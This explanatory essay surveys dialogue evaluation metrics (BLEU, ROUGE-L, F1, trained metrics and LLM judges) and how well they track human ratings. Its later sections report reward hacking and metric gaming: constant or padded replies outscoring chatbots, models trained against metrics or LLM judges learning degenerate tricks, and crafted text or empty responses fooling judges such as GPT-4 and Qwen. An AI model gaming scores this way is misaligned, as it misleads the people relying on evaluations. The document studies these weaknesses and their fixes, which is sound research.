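In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in a more constrained task, turning a list of facts about a hotel or restaurant into a sentence. Crowdworkers rated 2,460 sentences from three systems for informativeness (whether all the useful facts were there), naturalness, and quality (grammar and fluency). For each combination of system and dataset, the researchers picked the word-based metric that correlated best with the ratings. Even these best correlations were only 0.09 to 0.30 for informativeness, and never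 exceeded 0.20 in absolute value for naturalness or quality. Simple measures of sentence length and grammar usually correlated better with naturalness and quality.

This weakens the exception that Liu and colleagues allowed for systems that only have to put chosen content into words.

The pattern isn't universal, however. Novikova and colleagues list earlier studies with very different results for fluency. A metric related to BLEU had a correlation of 0.96 with ratings of clarity for whole systems that write weather forecasts, but −0.56 with fluency for paraphrases of news.

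### Why a garbled sentence can beat a good one

Two system outputs reported by Novikova and colleagues show how these errors happen. In the first, the system had to say that a hotel called the Donatello has internet access. The reference was "the donatello has internet", and the system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". Raters gave the system's sentence 6 out of 6.

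In the second example, the system had to describe a cheap fast-food restaurant by the river, with "x" standing for its name. The reference was "x is a cheap fastfood restaurant located near the riverside". The system produced "x is a restaurant on the riverside called located at the riverside and at ...", which raters gave a score of 1.

| | Human rating | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
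| Donatello sentence | 6 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Garbled restaurant sentence | 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

These scores are against the references quoted, with articles kept. All three metrics score the garbled sentence much higher. It contains seven of its reference's ten words in the right order, so F1 and ROUGE-L both count all seven. The repetitions between these words lower the two scores only by making the output longer. BLEU-2 also counts three matching pairs, "x is", "is a" and "the riverside".

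The Donatello sentence contains all the information in its reference, but it has eleven words to the reference's four, and only three of them match. It also mentions the internet before the name, so ROUGE-L counts only "the donatello".

None of the formulas measures grammar directly. Longer matches are indirect evidence of it, since a run of four words that also appears in a human reply is usually grammatical. But a fluent rewording has few such runs, and a bad sentence can contain several with nonsense in between. The scores track relevance slightly better, because replies on the same topic tend to share words, such as "restaurant" in replies about restaurants.

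### More references

One response is that the metrics are fine and the references are too few. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, added references of mixed quality and relied on human ratings to tell the good from the bad. They searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for messages and replies similar to those in their test set, and took up to 15 extra replies for each message. Crowdworkers then rated each extra reply in its new conversation, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from −1 to +1. Their metric, deltaBLEU, uses the ratings as weights. For a single reply *h* and references *r*ⱼ with weights *w*ⱼ, the n-gram precision is

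$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\ \max_{j:\,g\in r_j}\left\{w_j\cdot \#_g(h,r_j)\right\}}{\sum_{g}\ \max_{j}\left\{w_j\cdot \#_g(h)\right\}}$$

where #(*h*, *r*ⱼ) is the clipped number of matches for n-gram *g*, and #(*h*) is its count in the reply. Each match earns the weight of the best-rated reference that contains it. The denominator is what the reply would earn if all its n-grams matched the best reference of all.

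In one example, a message sympathises with two disappointed cousins. Its references include one rated 0.8 that contains the word "very", and one rated −0.7, "the weather in russia is very cool". If a system replies "very cool", both words match, so ordinary BLEU with all the references gives a single-word precision of 1. In deltaBLEU, "very" counts as 0.8, but "cool" counts as −0.7 because it occurs only in the bad reference. The precision is then 0.1/1.6, or about 0.06.

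Galley and colleagues tested the metrics on seven systems, one of which gave random replies. For blocks of 100 replies, they compared the difference between two systems' metric scores with the difference between the systems' human ratings. BLEU-2 with one reference had a Spearman correlation of 0.26. Adding only the well-rated references raised it to 0.34, while adding all the references raised it to 0.32, because BLEU treats good and bad references alike. DeltaBLEU with all the references reached 0.48.

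That is a real improvement, but it requires five human ratings for every extra reference. The correlation of 0.48 is also for blocks of 100 replies, and Galley and colleagues found that correlations rise with block size. Despite this, BLEU-2 did worse here on whole blocks than on Liu and colleagues' single replies, probably because five of the seven systems were versions of the same translation program and so differed much less in quality than a random line and a human reply do.

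Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, paid people to write four more reference replies for each of 6,740 points in the DailyDialog test conversations, which are about everyday life. In a sample, raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. The researchers scored each reply against all five references and kept the best score.

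| Spearman correlation, single replies | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |

In one of their examples, a customer asks for the bill and the system answers "sure, i 'll grab it and be right with you." Human raters gave this reply full marks. Its BLEU-2 score is 0.03 against the original reference, in which the waiter asks how everything was, and 0.33 with the new set of references, which includes "i 'll be right back with it".

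Extra references also corrected a ranking in which models outscored people. With one reference, replies written by people had a lower average ROUGE-L (0.168) than those of all three models that wrote their own text (0.185 to 0.209). With several references, the human replies scored highest, at 0.350 against 0.304 for the best model.

Gupta and colleagues found that the correlation with human judgements rose quickly up to three to five references, then slowly, and stopped rising at around eight. They take this to mean that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. If they are right, missing references can't be the main reason the correlations are so low. The correlation may instead have stopped rising because a few more references hardly help when hundreds of replies are possible. Gupta and colleagues point out that a question like "What did you do yesterday?" needs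 more references than an invitation to dance.

### Averages over whole systems

There is some evidence for another defence, that a metric can be useful for comparing systems even if it misjudges single replies. In all three of Novikova and colleagues' datasets, the system with more word overlap also had the higher average rating for informativeness. But the higher-overlap system was ahead on naturalness in only two datasets, and on quality in only one, where the gap was tiny.

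Mehri and Eskenazi's figures look better. On Topical-Chat, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L each had a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.90 with overall quality, and F1 had 0.60. On PersonaChat, F1 was highest at 1.00, followed by BLEU-4 at 0.80 and ROUGE-L at 0.00.

These correlations cover only five systems for Topical-Chat and four for PersonaChat, including a human writer in each. The other four on Topical-Chat are a single model with four ways of choosing the next word, and three of those had average ratings between 2.29 and 2.40 out of 5. With four systems, a metric that ordered them at random would rank them correctly one time in 24. F1 did worst on one dataset and best on the other, which suggests that chance played a large part.

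Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, tested 23 metrics on ten datasets with human ratings. Two of the datasets had only two systems, so every system-level correlation on them was +1 or −1. The largest dataset with references was DSTC6, from a 2017 competition, with 40,000 rated replies from 11 systems that answered Twitter messages. BLEU-4 had a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.05 on DSTC6 and ROUGE-L had 0.22; neither is distinguishable from zero. The best learned metric reached 0.67 on the same systems.

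Averaging over replies evidently didn't improve BLEU's correlation with human judgements here. The correlation for single replies in the same data was 0.30, so at least some of BLEU's errors must consistently favour particular systems. For example, a system that writes short, safe replies full of common phrases could get inflated scores on all of them.

### Weak systems and strong ones

Defenders can also point out that the early studies were small and used chatbots that are now very old. The DSTC6 data address the problem of size, with 40,000 replies from Twitter. BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.30 with human judgements and ROUGE-L had 0.33, close to the best figures that Liu and colleagues got from 100 replies.

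The evidence suggests that overlap metrics look better than they are when tested on older, weaker chatbots. The table gives Yeh and colleagues' Spearman correlations for single replies. DEB is a learned metric that needs no reference, trained first on Reddit conversations and then on replies that people wrote to be either relevant or misleadingly irrelevant.

| Rated replies | Systems | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | DEB |
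|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC6 (Twitter) | simpler | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Topical-Chat | simpler | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| PersonaChat | simpler | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| ConvAI2 | better | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| DailyDialog | better | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | better | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.40 |

Yeh and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of mistakes systems make. Weak systems often produce irrelevant words, which a comparison with the reference detects. Better systems stay on topic, so the differences between their replies are in meaning, which word counts don't measure. Novikova and colleagues found the same pattern within a single set of outputs. Word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the ratings for the least informative sentences, and at most 0.2 for average and good ones.

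PersonaChat doesn't fit this explanation, since its systems were simple too. The difference may depend on how much the situation determines the words. Every Topical-Chat reply should use a given fact, so a good reply and the reference will often share words from that fact. Of the qualities rated in Mehri and Eskenazi's Topical-Chat data, ROUGE-L correlated most strongly with how well a reply used the fact (0.33).

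We should also expect low correlations for strong systems because, if nearly every reply is good, the ratings hardly vary and most of the remaining variation is disagreement between raters. But this can't explain the whole drop, because DEB had correlations of 0.36 to 0.50 on the same replies where BLEU and ROUGE-L did badly. Today's chat models are far better than any system in the table, so in open-ended conversation there are probably even fewer differences in quality between their replies for overlap metrics to detect.

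### LLM judges

Since about 2023, the usual alternative has been an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to rate a text. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, compared scores from people, LLM judges and all three overlap metrics. They studied LAPDOG, a chatbot that plays an assigned character and retrieves short stories to make the character richer. Its developers had used F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L to both train and evaluate it.

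Two people and two language models rated three replies to each of 20 test conversations: LAPDOG's, a simpler system's and the original human one. The people and the language models largely agreed, but their ratings diverged from the metrics. Zhang and Traum also give two invented examples, much like replies A and B to the cinema invitation. One contradicts the reference but has an F1 of 0.89, and the other is an acceptable rewording with an F1 of 0. The study is small, and one of the two human raters was an author, so it is better evidence that the metrics can be wrong than of how often they are.

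Zhang and Traum also found that LAPDOG's code had deleted some messages from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. Even the reference reply may make no sense in a damaged conversation. The overlap scores did not reveal these errors because they are calculated without using the conversation.

Other recent results for LLM judges vary widely. *MultiTalk* (2026), which evaluates speech models in conversations among several people, reports Spearman correlations with human raters of 0.85 to 0.89 for one judge and 0.73 to 0.77 for another, on 100 samples. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) covers conversations with coding assistants. On 360 of them, the weighted kappa between the judge's ratings and people's was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When people's ratings showed a clear difference between two systems, the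 judge ranked them in the same order every time for naturalness and 84% of the time for coherence.

At the other extreme, *StoryMI* (2026) found almost no correlation (below 0.10) between an LLM judge's ratings and people's ratings of the coherence, naturalness and empathy of generated therapy conversations. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with people on two of the qualities rated, intentionality and style, even after much work on its instructions. BLEU-2's correlations on Twitter were about as low, though figures from such different material aren't really comparable.

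Small changes to a judge model's instructions can greatly affect how closely its scores follow human judgements. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge overall quality. The correlation between its scores and human judgements was 0.63 for replies written by humans and 0.00 for replies written by models. When the researchers put more examples in the instructions and chose them at random, the correlation for model-written replies rose to 0.66.

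In a 2025 shared task, teams competed to rate whole conversations automatically on ten qualities, from empathy to relevance. The task didn't use overlap metrics, because a live conversation with a chatbot has no reference. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 120 conversations between students and six chatbots. The organisers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Their own baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple prompt, beat both competing teams. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.17 on average and 0.38 for overall quality. All the automatic evaluators ranked the Mistral chatbot much higher than the students did. A larger model would probably have done better, but the results show that conversations with strong chatbots are hard to rate automatically.

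Low correlations for LLM judges can also come from uniformly high ratings. In an extreme case from *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, the judge gave one system's replies exactly the same rating as people 87% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.19 because people had rated nearly everything highly. Kappa was above 0.6 on factual questions about earlier conversations, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

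### Benchmarks of conversational memory

Researchers still regularly use F1 and BLEU-1 for factual questions like these. LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark by Maharana and colleagues, tests whether a system can remember what people told each other over weeks or months. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), it consists of ten conversations between pairs of people, each with 19 to 32 sessions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) lists 1,986 questions, but researchers normally leave out a set of trick questions and use the other 1,540.

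Several memory systems from 2026, including *Cognis*, *MemMachine* and *Mem++*, report F1, BLEU-1 and an LLM judge's score on LoCoMo. *MemMachine* and *Mem++* treat the judge's score as the main one. *Mem++* explains that F1 and BLEU-1 reward exact wording and can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently.

*Synthius-Mem* (2026) drops F1 altogether. In its example, a system is asked what pets someone has, and the correct answer is "Two cats and a dog." The system's answer, "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey," contains every word of the correct answer but gets an F1 of only 0.5 under SQuAD's rules. *Synthius-Mem* also claims that every memory system of the last two years uses an LLM judge rather than F1. That is an overstatement, because *MemMachine*, which is on its list, reports both measures.

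*Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) gives a worse example. When asked how many doctor's appointments someone had in March, the system's reply gave the number as two and named both doctors. The expected answer was "2", and the reply's F1 was 7.7 out of 100. (Counting exact word matches would give 0, because "2" and "two" are different tokens.) In the same paper's results on another memory benchmark, LongMemEval-S, four LLM judges all ranked the four systems in the same order. A human evaluation of all 500 answers was consistent with the judges.

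The choice of metric greatly affects the published scores. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, the judge's score and F1 for the same answers differ by 27.5 points. The paper still uses F1 as its main measure for comparisons with other systems, because the earlier academic results in those comparisons are F1 scores. Comparing one system's judge score with another's F1 would make the first system appear to be a large improvement.

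F1 is easier to defend here than in chat because a question about someone's pets has one correct answer. The main difficulty is that systems word that answer differently and add detail. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) addresses this by simplifying every system's answers in the same way before computing F1 and BLEU-1. Simplification could not help with replies to a cinema invitation, because good replies differ in what they say.

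LLM judges make scores from different papers harder to compare. The judge in *Cognis* accepts answers that are off by one on questions about time, and *Synthius-Mem* notes that one popular set of instructions tells the judge to be generous. F1 at least follows a published formula, so anyone using the same answers and normalisation rules will get the same number.

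## How poor replies get high scores

Overlap metrics make systematic errors, so simple strategies can get high scores for bad replies, sometimes without using the conversation at all. Weak correlation with human judgments doesn't by itself show that a metric can be exploited this way, because no strategy would reliably benefit from random errors.

### A word list that outscored every chatbot

The clearest case is ConvAI2, the 2018 competition for chatbots that play an assigned character. Entrants had 17,878 conversations between people to train on, and the organisers scored the chatbots on 6,634 hidden test examples with 100 new characters. The Hugging Face team came first on all three automatic scores, with an F1 of 19.5 out of 100.

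Dinan and colleagues found that a program could get a higher F1 than Hugging Face's model by answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like". They made up this reply from several frequent words in the training data. It scored 20.5 on the validation set, against 19.1 for Hugging Face's model, and 19.6 on the test set.

Six teams went on to the human round. Crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each chatbot and rated their enjoyment of each conversation from 1 to 4. Five of the six chatbots also had an F1 score.

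| | F1 | Human rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| ADAPT Centre | 18.39 | 1.60 |
| Lost in Conversation | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 16.01 | 1.92 |

Lost in Conversation won the competition, while ADAPT Centre, with the second-best F1, came last. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.2, but five systems are too few to generalise from. Adding one of the organisers' baselines, which chose existing human messages, lowers the correlation to 0.14. That baseline had an F1 of only 11.9, but people rated it 2.44, higher than three of the five entrants in the table.

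Dinan and colleagues wanted to know why Hugging Face had lost despite its good automatic scores. Two annotators reread a sample of conversations without knowing which chatbot was which, and they also preferred Lost in Conversation. They often complained that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it started a reply with a question word, such as "what" or "how", 107 times, compared with only 12 times for people.

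The organisers call this explanation tentative, but it is consistent with the fact that F1 scores each reply separately. Each question may be a reasonable reply to the message before it, but a person who has to answer one question after another notices that the conversation isn't progressing.

### Why common words win

A short calculation explains the success of the word list. Suppose that the reference has *m* words and the reply has *n* different words, and that word *i* of the reply has a chance *q*ᵢ of appearing in the reference. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length, so its expected value is

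$$E[F_1]=\frac{2S}{m+n},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

Adding a new word with chance *q* adds *q* to the sum and 1 to the combined length. The expected score goes up if

$$\frac{2(S+q)}{m+n+1}>\frac{2S}{m+n}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{S}{m+n}=\frac{E[F_1]}{2}$$

Adding a word to a reply raises its expected F1 if the word's chance of appearing in the reference is more than half the current expected F1. When F1 is around 0.2, as in ConvAI2, this is true of any word found in more than about 10% of references.

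If a typical reference has eleven words, the nine-word list scores 0.196 by matching about two of them. Each listed word would then appear in about 22% of references on average, more than twice the required share. Adding a word found in 20% of references would raise the score to 0.206. Adding "sculptor", which might appear in 1%, would lower it to 0.188, and an informative reply contains many such rare words.

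The calculation assumes a fixed reference length, but the length varies in real data, which shifts the threshold somewhat. A repeated word also adds less to the score than a new one, because a second "i" counts only if the reference has two. The organisers' list contains neither "a" nor "the", presumably because the scoring program, like SQuAD's, deleted articles before counting.

A chatbot can do better than a fixed list because it sees the conversation and can guess which words are likely. But F1 also rewards hedging between guesses. Suppose half of people would answer a question with "yes" and the other half with "no". Answering "yes" has an expected F1 of 0.5. Answering "yes no" always shares one word with the reference, so it always scores 2/3. ROUGE-L gives the same result, so both metrics score a contradiction higher than either sensible answer. BLEU over single words doesn't, because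 the precision of "yes no" is always 1/2, the same as the expected score for "yes".

### Stock phrases and BLEU

The ConvAI2 word list also scores poorly on BLEU-4. It contains common pairs such as "I am" and "to do", but hardly anyone writes "am you to do" or "and your is like". If no four-word runs match anywhere in the test set, unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero. A program that ignores the conversation can score well on BLEU only by using a complete phrase that many people use.

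*Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which one such phrase did very well. Chatbots had to join Reddit discussions about a web page. Each of the 2,208 test messages had five human replies as references and a sixth that the organisers scored as if it were an entrant. They also scored three baselines. One always replied "I don't know what you mean", another picked a random human reply from the training data, and the third was a simple neural network.

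Ruan, Ling and colleagues entered the competition and report the official scores in *Promoting Diversity for End-to-End Conversation Response Generation* (2019). BLEU is on a scale of 0 to 100, and the human rating is the average of the scores for relevance and interest.

| | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | NIST | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know what you mean" | 12.8 | 2.87 | 0.18 | 2.46 |
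| Random human reply | 6.7 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Simple neural network | 14.8 | 1.82 | 0.92 | 2.80 |
| Sixth human reply | 12.4 | 3.13 | 2.65 | 3.55 |

The constant reply scored higher on BLEU-4 than every submitted system, none of which reached 2. It even scored higher than the human replies on BLEU-2 and BLEU-3, but people rated it only slightly above a random reply.

Yoshino and colleagues attribute the constant reply's high score to the use of several references. When five people reply to a message, at least one of them often writes something like "I don't know", and the constant reply gets credit for matching it, however specific the other four are. With a single reference, nearly all the systems outscored the constant reply. Extra references improved BLEU's correlation with human ratings in Gupta and colleagues' study, but they can also raise the score of a bland reply.

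NIST, a variant of BLEU, gives more weight to informative matches, so always replying "I don't know" scores almost nothing. But NIST also scored random replies well above the neural network's, even though people preferred the network's. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the network scored lower because its replies contained so little information.

People respond to the same message in very different ways, so a real human reply can score lower than a bland one. *DialoGPT* (2019), which describes a chatbot model tested on Reddit data, points out that a generated reply may be closer to the references than another person's reply is. This makes the generated reply more typical, but not more human.

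The stock phrase that scores highest depends on the data. In the 2017 competition that used Twitter messages, many of the references suggested taking the conversation offline. *DSTC6 Task 2 MSR System Description* (2017) warns that this may have favoured bland replies. A chatbot that made the same suggestion in response to every message could have matched long parts of many references.

### Copying, padding and contradiction

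A reply can also match words in the reference answer by copying the question, because a question and its answer often share names and topic words. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested this in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, using ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with paragraph-length answers. One baseline repeated the question five times, and another gave a random answer from the training data.

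| ROUGE-L (0–100) | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |

Both baselines scored higher than RAG, a system that searches for relevant documents before writing an answer. The repeated question also beat BART + DPR, another such system, on the validation set. Repeating the question brings the text closer to the length of a real answer. It also makes ROUGE-L less sensitive to word order, because a common subsequence can take one word from the first copy, then a word that appears earlier in the question from the second copy, and so on.

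In one example, the question is about protecting electronics from solar flares. A random answer about fast lanes on the internet has a ROUGE-L of 19.4, while a real human answer has 18.6.

Krishna and colleagues' system, which was top of the public leaderboard, also benefited from the metric's errors. Its ROUGE-L was higher than that of human answers, which scored 21.2 when the longest answer to each question was compared with the others. But when people saw both, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Krishna and colleagues suspect that length helped, since cutting the system's answers short lowered their scores. Length probably matters less for one-line chat replies. When they trained the same system on conversations with single-sentence replies, its ROUGE-L fell below that of the systems it had beaten.

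In role-playing conversations, a chatbot can also copy from the description of its character. ConvAI2's organisers often saw chatbots repeat these descriptions almost word for word. Zhang and Traum give an example from LAPDOG, the chatbot that retrieves stories. Just after its character has said that he is an electrician in Texas, LAPDOG says, "I'm a recluse and I build robots," which comes from the description but has nothing to do with the conversation. Such a line will match the reference whenever the person playing the character mentioned the same fact.

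Padding alone can raise a short reply's BLEU score. The fragment "let's do something active" is so short that it scores only 0.287 against the nine-word refusal to see a film. If a program adds "film film film" to the end, the four precisions fall from 1 to 4/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4, but the brevity penalty rises from 0.287 to 0.751, which means a smaller deduction. BLEU-4 rises to 0.309. F1, by contrast, falls from 0.615 to 0.5. Over a whole test set, BLEU compares only the total lengths, so padding in one reply can make up for brevity in another.

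The most worrying bad replies are fluent but reverse the meaning of the reference, because a reader who can't see the reference may not notice anything wrong. Zhang and Traum invented an example in which the reply contradicts the reference by changing only "Yes" to "No", and it has an F1 of 0.89.

Reversing the meaning of a reply lowers its score less when the reply is longer. If a twenty-word reply matches the reference except for one changed word, its F1 is 0.95. Inserting "not" lowers the score even less than changing a word, since every word of the reference remains. Adding it to a reply that matches a nine-word reference gives an F1 and ROUGE-L of 18/19, or 0.947. BLEU also depends on where the change is. Changing the first word breaks only one matching run of each length, while changing a word in the middle can break four of the four-word runs.

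### Trained metrics

Metrics trained on conversations don't depend on matching a reference, but they also have loopholes. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) examined six metrics that use only the conversation and the reply. For each metric and each of three datasets, they trained a chatbot ten times to maximize the metric, then looked at the most successful run.

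The chatbots typically learned to copy parts of the conversation, give the same reply to everything, or fill a fixed template with words from the conversation. In 15 of the 18 combinations of measure and dataset, the resulting replies scored higher on average than replies written by people.

Many of the fixed replies were ordinary sentences that would be fine in the right conversation. On DailyDialog, the chatbot trained on a metric called MAUDE always replied, "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" This reply's average MAUDE score was 0.985, compared with 0.898 for human replies. Other chatbots kept asking what people did for a living or in their free time, much as Hugging Face's chatbot had annoyed people with questions.

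Another metric, ATT, did worse. On PersonaChat, it gave a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words an average score of 0.813, and human replies 0.002.

Deriu and colleagues also tried simply copying the conversation, which requires no training. One of the six scores was Mehri and Eskenazi's, which is trained to distinguish the real next message from a random one. On DailyDialog, copies averaged 0.998 on this score and human replies 0.928. The result makes sense because real next messages usually stay on topic, unlike random ones, so a model can learn to treat shared topics and words as evidence that a message is real. All of a copy's topics and words are shared with the conversation. Of the six scores, only ATT consistently rejected copies.

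High accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't rule out such errors. In an experiment with Sudoku puzzles, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier that judged 99.3% of test grids correctly but accepted 1,000 out of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7.

### LLM judges

LLM judges are harder to fool with a random fixed sentence, but carefully designed text can work. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with another model's. They entered programs that returned the same text for every request.

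When the text only urged the judge to prefer it, the program won less than 1% of comparisons. A text designed to disrupt the judge's reading of the comparison had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified result from a real model. This is a serious problem for leaderboards, where someone might cheat. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, which are unlikely to produce such a text by accident.

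In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions with known answers, using the language model Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to check each response against the correct answer. The training itself exposed a weakness in the judge. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

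The researchers then gave ten such empty responses, including a single colon and a blank space, to a range of judges. The table shows how often the judges marked them correct on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
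| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

An overlap metric wouldn't make this mistake, since a colon shares no words with a correct answer. Asking the judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote among several judgements, didn't reliably help, but leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped considerably.

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to resist the trick. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, even though those responses were not among the added examples. The smaller of the two judges still agreed closely with people on real answers (kappa 0.90).

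Some evidence suggests that LLM judges of conversation reward the same tricks as overlap metrics. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* describes training a small language model on DailyDialog with another small model as the judge. The judge scored each reply by comparing its meaning and completeness with what a person had actually said. These scores rose steadily during training. But when human annotators compared the trained models' replies with the real ones, without knowing which were which, the models won none of the comparisons, down from 36.5% before training.

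The trained models wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details for no reason, asked unnecessary questions and repeated recent messages word for word. They also put several alternative replies in parentheses, which is the same hedge as answering "yes no". When the researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward for suitable length, the models learned new ones.

All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. It was too expensive to use for training, so the comparison covers only tricks that models learned against a weaker judge. A model trained against Claude might have found different ones.

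## Does training on a single metric improve the text?

Training on one overlap metric usually raises that metric's score but doesn't reliably improve the text. In an experiment on grammar correction, human ratings rose along with the score. In translation, people mostly noticed little difference, and training a summariser on ROUGE-L alone made its summaries much harder to read. The experiments in this section cover only these three tasks, not dialogue.

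### How a score becomes a training signal

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the probability of each next word. Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the model's error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. This only works if the error changes smoothly, but BLEU does not. A tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the words of a reply, and therefore its score, unchanged, and when a word does change, the score jumps.

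The average score over all the replies a model might write does change smoothly, because it depends on how probable each reply is. Let *p*_θ(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives reply *y* to conversation *x*, and let *r*(*y*) be the metric's score. The average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$$

There are far too many possible replies to add up. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which turns the slope of *J* into an average over replies that the model itself generates:

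$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. Only the model's probabilities need a slope. The metric just supplies a number, so any scoring program will do.

The model writes one or more replies to a prompt and the metric scores them. The training program subtracts a baseline *b*, often the average score of the replies, from each score. It then adjusts the parameters to make replies that scored above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting *b* doesn't change the estimated slope on average, because the probabilities add up to 1, but it makes each estimate less noisy. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) credits Williams (1992) with both the method and the baseline.

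Suppose a model can give only two replies to the cinema invitation, and has one adjustable number for each. It gives reply A, the sensible acceptance, 60% of the time, and reply B, the muddled near-copy of the reference, 40% of the time. A has an F1 of 0 and B has an F1 of 0.824, so the average is 0.33. Because B scores above the average, an average update with a step size of 1 raises its share to just under 50%, and further updates take it towards 100%. As that happens, the average F1 more than doubles, but the replies get worse.

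### The KL penalty and mixed training

Nothing in the formula keeps the text fluent, so researchers usually add a safeguard. One is the KL penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtract it from the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *p*₀ is the model before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty's strength. If the trained model gives a reply ten times as often as the original, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the reward falls by 0.23. The *k* in the earlier gibberish calculation was 1/β, so halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 made a rare fault common.

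Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on one kind of output, and it keeps the output similar to the text they trained their reward model on. An overlap metric has no training data, but the second reason still applies in a way, because people have checked the metric against human ratings only on certain kinds of text.

The other common safeguard is to continue ordinary training at the same time. The mixed objective is the average reward plus a small multiple of the log-probability that the model assigns to the human-written reference. This moves the model towards what people wrote, whereas a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point, including any faults it already had.

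### GRPO

Many recent projects use GRPO, which researchers introduced in 2024 to train DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics. Older methods often train a second network to predict how well a reply will score, and use the prediction as the baseline. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO removes this network to save cost. It compares each reply with others to the same prompt instead. If a group of *G* replies has scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of reply *i* is

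$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the reply gets this same advantage. Clipping limits how much a change in a token's probability can add to the training objective within one update. *Part I* (2025) describes the KL penalty as a separate term in that objective rather than a deduction from the reward.

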